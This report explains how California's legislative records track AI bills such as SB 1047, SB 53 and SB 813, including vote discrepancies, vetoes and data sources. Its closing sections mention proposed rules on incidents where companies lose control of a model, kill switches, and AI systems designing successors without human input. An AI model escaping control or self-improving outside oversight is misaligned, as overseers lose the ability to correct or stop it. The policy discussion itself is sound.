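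SB 1047 has a smaller discrepancy. CalMatters reported the Assembly vote as 48–15, but the official history has 48–16. Probably one member who hadn't voted added a no vote later. According to the California Globe, Rule 106 lets members change a recorded vote on the same day, but the clerk can record the change only after the member announces it to the Assembly.

Such changes are routine. The California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records that two members switched from "Aye" to "Not Voting" on another bill, AB 2801, on the day SB 1047 passed. The *Assembly Journal* (2025) has more examples from September 13, including a member who switched from "Aye" to "No" on AB 572. In both cases, the printed totals already include the changes.

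The front page of the California Assembly's Journal describes it as the "Official record of rollcall votes", so it is the place to settle a disagreement over a floor vote. Each bill's history gives the Journal page number, which is 6719 for SB 1047 and 3432 for SB 53.

The third discrepancy is within LegiScan's page on SB 53, where the history gives the privacy committee's vote on July 16, 2025, as 9–0 but the roll call gives it as 10–0. The committee's September analysis also gives 10–0, and the Assembly floor analysis names all ten members who voted aye, so 10–0 is almost certainly right. A late vote in committee could explain the difference, but the record does not confirm this. Rules 104 and 106 refer to the Assembly's Chief Clerk and appear to concern floor votes rather than committee votes.

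LegiScan also lists SB 53's concurrence vote twice, under September 12 and September 13, with identical totals. Anyone counting votes by computer would need to remove the duplicate.

### The veto of SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models according to their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems can do and that could keep pace with the technology.

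Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped shape the bill, and he denied that it lacked an empirical basis. He said the veto left companies building extremely powerful AI without binding restrictions from American policymakers. He had already defended the size threshold in the April analysis, arguing that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. Models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be larger than any trained by then, so he thought it prudent to test them for dangerous capabilities before release.

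The bill's text partly addresses Newsom's concern about keeping pace, because it would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. His objection about size is harder to answer because, as the Assembly privacy committee's staff pointed out in June, only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum. Regulators could not have extended the definition to a dangerous model that cost less.

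SB 53 did not resolve this objection either. It kept the computing threshold and added one based on revenue. Industry groups pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as evidence that small developers could build powerful models. Newsom signed the bill anyway, though its duties were much lighter than SB 1047's.

In September 2025, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses summarized the veto in one sentence that mentioned the need for evidence and adaptability but not the objection about size. The veto message itself is the better source for a governor's reasons.

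SB 1047 died when the two-year session ended on November 30, 2024, but its record can make the bill look unfinished because the last line of its history is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". A vetoed bill goes back to the house where it began, which can vote to override the veto. The Senate, where SB 1047 began, held no such vote.

BillSponsor still labels SB 1047 "Active", directly above the date of the veto. It last updated the page on October 11, 2024, when the legislature could still theoretically have overridden the veto, which may explain the label. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received there when it passed.

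## How journalists and researchers use the record, and what it leaves out

Readers who know a bill's number and session can go straight to its page. Bill numbering starts again every two years, so LegInfo's web addresses include both the number and the session. The identifier for SB 813, a 2026 law on AI auditing, is 202520260SB813. LegiScan's *CA SB813* has links to LegInfo that also end in a code for each version, from 99INT for the introduced text down to 89CHP for the chaptered one. The official PDFs print the same version number at the foot of each page.

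### Finding a bill without its number

Readers can also search by keyword or author, or browse a session's list of bills, according to Fresno State Library's research guide *Bill information for sessions 1999-2000*. An author search works well for SB 1047 and SB 53 because Wiener wrote both, but it helps less with AI legislation in general, which now comes from many members.

Keyword searches are not fully reliable. A search of subject lines for "safety" or "frontier" would miss SB 53, the state's main law on the safety of frontier models, because its official subject line is "Artificial intelligence models: large developers". A full-text search for "frontier" would find it, but would also return SB 813, whose digest cites SB 53 as existing law.

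Subject lines can also change as a bill does. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) had the heading "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations". By January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) had a longer heading that began "California AI Standards and Safety Commission". The chaptered law has the heading "Independent verification organizations". None of the three headings contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

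A code section is a more dependable starting point, and the library's guide points to tables of the sections that each session's bills affect. Government documents often cite sections without bill numbers. For example, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, sets a deadline under section 8898.1 of the Government Code. SB 813 added the chapter that starts at section 8898, so the deadline concerns that law.

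### AI bills of the 2026 session

The Legislature sent Newsom 1,160 bills, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). On September 9 he signed two on AI auditing. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, directs the Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary.

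The second, AB 1405 by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires the same agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

On September 30 Newsom signed several laws protecting workers. The president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, Lorena Gonzalez, singled out four: SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331 and AB 1883. In the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the summary of the worker protections includes these:

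- Employers may not rely on AI alone when they discipline or dismiss someone.
- Employers must disclose when an AI system is the cause of a mass layoff.
- Employers may not use surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms.

The summary doesn't match these rules to bill numbers, so readers have to open the bills to find out which bill contains which rule. A search for AI in the titles would miss AB 1331, "Workplace surveillance", and AB 1883, "Workplace surveillance tools".

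### The lawsuit over bulk data

Looking up one bill is easy, but answering broader questions, such as how often each member votes no, requires data on thousands of bills. Until 2009, the Legislative Counsel's website offered that data only as plain text, one bill at a time.

MAPLight.org, a nonprofit that studies money in politics, wanted to compare campaign donations with votes. In 2008 it and the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, sued the Legislative Counsel's office for a copy of the full database. When it announced the suit, the coalition predicted that MAPLight's work would "prove embarrassing to legislators".

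The office put a structured database online after the groups sued, and the parties settled in June 2009, according to The FOI Advocate's *Groups win access to Calif. lawmakers database* (2009). The settlement also required the office to pay $65,000 toward the groups' legal fees, according to the San Francisco Press Club's *Settlement results in new tool for reporters*.

The database consists of linked tables of bills, versions, histories, analyses and individual votes. California Legislative Information's *pubinfo news* (2016), the office's log of changes to the files, lists downloads going back to the 1989–90 session, ten years before LegInfo's own bills begin. The office did not add a separate table for veto messages until 2012. When it stopped updating its old website in November 2016, California Legislative Information (2016) told people who had been "scraping" its pages, or copying them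 with a program, to use the downloads instead.

According to the log, the downloads also do not carry over deletions, so a faulty record that the office deletes stays in existing copies. The fix recommended in the log is to delete the current session's data and reload it every Sunday.

This might explain why LegiScan lists the Senate's final vote on SB 53 under both September 12 and September 13. If the office first entered the wrong date and later replaced the record, a copy that nobody had reloaded would contain both. This is only a guess, because LegiScan gives no explanation.

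### What LegiScan and Digital Democracy add

LegiScan covers legislatures across the country and sends email alerts when a bill moves. Its *California Legislative Datasets* offers weekly files of bills, votes and legislators going back to the 2009–10 session, in formats that are simpler to load than the state's database. Anyone may reuse the files with credit.

The files are useful for broad patterns but less reliable for exact counts. For SB 813, LegiScan's roll call lists the Senate's concurrence vote as 39–0, but its bill history lists it as 37–0. A reporter writing about a particular vote should check the house's Journal.

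In Oregon, the Capital Chronicle checked LegiScan's figures against tallies from the legislature's internal system before using LegiScan's data to report on lawmakers who missed votes. The two agreed within a few percentage points, according to OPB's *Republican governor hopefuls among Oregon lawmakers who missed more than one-third* (2026).

CalMatters' Digital Democracy takes its voting data from LegInfo and adds video and transcripts of hearings. LegInfo doesn't publish campaign donations, so reporters have to get that data elsewhere. CBS News' *Digital Democracy* lists an investigation of oil money's influence among the projects its California reporters have produced with the database.

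Hearing transcripts can supply facts missing from a bill's text. At the September 11, 2025, hearing on SB 53, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the latest amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

Transcripts need checking too. CalMatters' transcript of that hearing labels one supporter's remarks with a different surname from the one she gives.

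Video can also show a vote that a member later changed. On AB 1990, Assembly Member Rick Chavez Zbur voted no but changed his vote after the bill passed, so the official record lists him as not voting. KQED reported the change using Digital Democracy's video of the roll call.

### Tracing how SB 53 changed

The San Francisco Public Press published two articles on SB 53, one just after Newsom signed it and another in December 2025. Its reporter, Jason Winshell, compared successive versions of the bill and annotated the late changes. He also compared the whistleblower rules with those in SB 1047, the recommendations of Newsom's expert group, and laws covering industries such as aviation and railroads.

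Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The final law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press found that this excluded thousands of lower-level staff, as well as freelancers and temporary workers.

It also found that the rule on reporting stolen models became narrower. The July draft would have required companies to report theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if this could create a safety risk. After September 5, companies had to report such an event only if it caused death or injury.

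Anyone can check these findings against the versions on LegInfo, but one of the newsroom's conclusions goes too far. Its comparison table lists SB 53's whistleblowers as "Not protected" before harm occurs. According to the digest in CalMatters' copy of the law, a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which covers warnings about future harm. The article acknowledges an exception for predicted catastrophes, although the threshold is high, at more than 50 people killed or injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

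The December article also described all of the bill's provisions as weakened. But the newsroom's earlier article had reported that the September 5 amendments lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, which made the law cover more events.

The earlier San Francisco Public Press article gives the Assembly vote as 57–7, but the official history has 59–7. The lower figure may be a mistake, or a count taken before the last members added their votes.

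That article also compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision. The New York bill set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offenses, while SB 53 capped them at $1 million per violation. The New York bill also required companies to report incidents that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. LegInfo covers only the California side of such comparisons.

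### Counting votes that members didn't cast

For an April 2024 investigation, CalMatters (2024) analyzed more than one million votes that sitting legislators had cast since 2017. The data came from LegInfo and covered committee and floor votes on bills, but not routine resolutions.

Democrats, who controlled both houses, voted "no" less than 1 percent of the time on average, compared with 21 percent for Republicans. Unrecorded votes averaged 4.5 percent for Democrats and about 12 percent for Republicans. At least 15 bills died in 2023 because too few members voted for them, even though opponents hadn't cast enough "no" votes to defeat them.

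One bill would have warned convicted fentanyl dealers that they could face murder charges if they sold the drug again and someone died. It had 22 cosponsors from both parties but failed in the Senate Public Safety Committee when four Democrats, including Wiener, stayed silent during the roll call. Video of the hearing showed that the members were present, which the roll call alone would not have shown.

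CalMatters repeated the analysis for 2025 and found at least 22 bills that failed this way. The average Democrat missed close to 100 votes out of about 2,200, and the average Republican nearly 400. These totals include both deliberate abstentions and absences, and LegInfo doesn't distinguish between them.

The data can identify members worth asking about missed votes, but a high total doesn't show that someone was dodging them. Bauer-Kahan missed 299 votes in 2025, but she told reporters that more than 200 were excused absences, many of them for discussions about AI policy, according to CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting*.

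### Trackers and ready-made datasets

Trackers save readers from working through every bill, but their summaries can overstate what the law requires. Johnson wrote in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, an entry in CalMatters' bill tracker, that SB 53 requires AI makers to test their models for dangerous abilities. The chaptered digest doesn't mention a separate testing requirement, although large developers may well have to test their models to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

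Datasets can also go out of date quickly. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, has a dataset of bills from the 2025–26 session, with links to their LegInfo pages. Its dates end on May 17, 2026, so a researcher who used it to count the session's AI laws would miss every bill Newsom signed in September.

### Private negotiations and unpublished letters

LegInfo shows each change to SB 53 but not who proposed it. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group. When the newsroom asked who had made particular edits, a spokesperson said the office could not answer.

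The Public Press also requested legislative records that might show who had influenced the bill. The Senate Rules Committee released only an archive of letters sent to other committees. It withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows, but doesn't require, the Legislature to keep them private.

LegInfo also has no collection of position letters. Committee analyses list who wrote and quote selected passages, but they often leave out the full arguments. At the September 11 hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce's representative kept her testimony brief and referred members to her letter for the group's remaining concerns. Someone who wants to know exactly what the Chamber asked for has to get the letter from the group or the Legislature.

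Older correspondence is sometimes in an archive. The Online Archive of California's *Inventory of the California State Senate Rules Committee* describes 315 cubic feet of bill files, which are far from a complete record of negotiations but may contain draft floor analyses and, occasionally, letters.

Some negotiators also sign non-disclosure agreements, as CalMatters (2024) reported they did on an earlier bill. A later bill to ban such agreements in legislative negotiations died in committee. Only one Democrat voted against it, but five others didn't vote.

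### Why a bill stopped

The suspense file presents a similar problem. SB 813 went onto the file on May 12, 2025, and the May 23 entry in its history is "Held in committee and under submission". That often ends a bill, but 2025 was the first year of a two-year session, and McNerney revived SB 813 with amendments on January 5, 2026.

Comparing the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* shows how the bill changed. The earlier version would have let private organizations certify AI models as safe and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The January version removed that protection and proposed a state commission. Amendments on August 24 dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency.

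Senate Judiciary Committee staff had criticized the legal protection before the Appropriations Committee held the bill, and that criticism may have contributed to the decision. But the bill's history doesn't include a reason, and the entry would be the same if the committee had held the bill over concerns about costs.

The record of AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill on discrimination by automated systems, is similarly brief. A later committee analysis notes that the bill "died without a vote on the Senate Floor". KQED reported that Bauer-Kahan withdrew it because the Senate Appropriations Committee had narrowed it to employment, and that she planned to return with a stronger bill.

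Studies that look only at defeats in roll-call votes will miss most of the bills that fail. Digital Democracy's count of failed bills, published in the Santa Barbara Independent, includes 364 that their authors withdrew. Newsom vetoed 189, more than seven times as many as the Legislature voted down.

### What happens after signing

A bill's page offers little new information once the bill becomes law. It may not even include the governor's reasons for signing, because section 10248 requires the Legislative Counsel to publish veto messages but not signing messages. Newsom's messages on AB 1331 and AB 1883, for instance, are on his own website.

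The page also doesn't show whether companies comply. LegInfo includes SB 53's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents, but not the reports themselves, which the bill exempts from the state's public records law.

The bill records also leave out the order Governor Newsom issued on his own authority in September, which set earlier deadlines. According to SB 813's digest, the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set up the system for verification organizations. Newsom ordered the agency to publish the application requirements and criteria by May 1, 2027. He also moved up work on AB 1405's registry to December 1, 2027, more than a year before the deadline in the law.

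The same order asked the agency to study stricter rules and make recommendations by November 16. These included placing independent verification organizations inside the largest AI companies, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that the request revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047. The bill's history does not show this connection.

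Newsom's office released the recommendations on November 18. They call for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes these as required standards, but they are still proposals in an agency report.

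On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills that drew on the report. He planned to issue another executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing before any of the bills passed, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). The new Legislature takes office on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on". A draft has no bill number or LegInfo page until a member introduces it.
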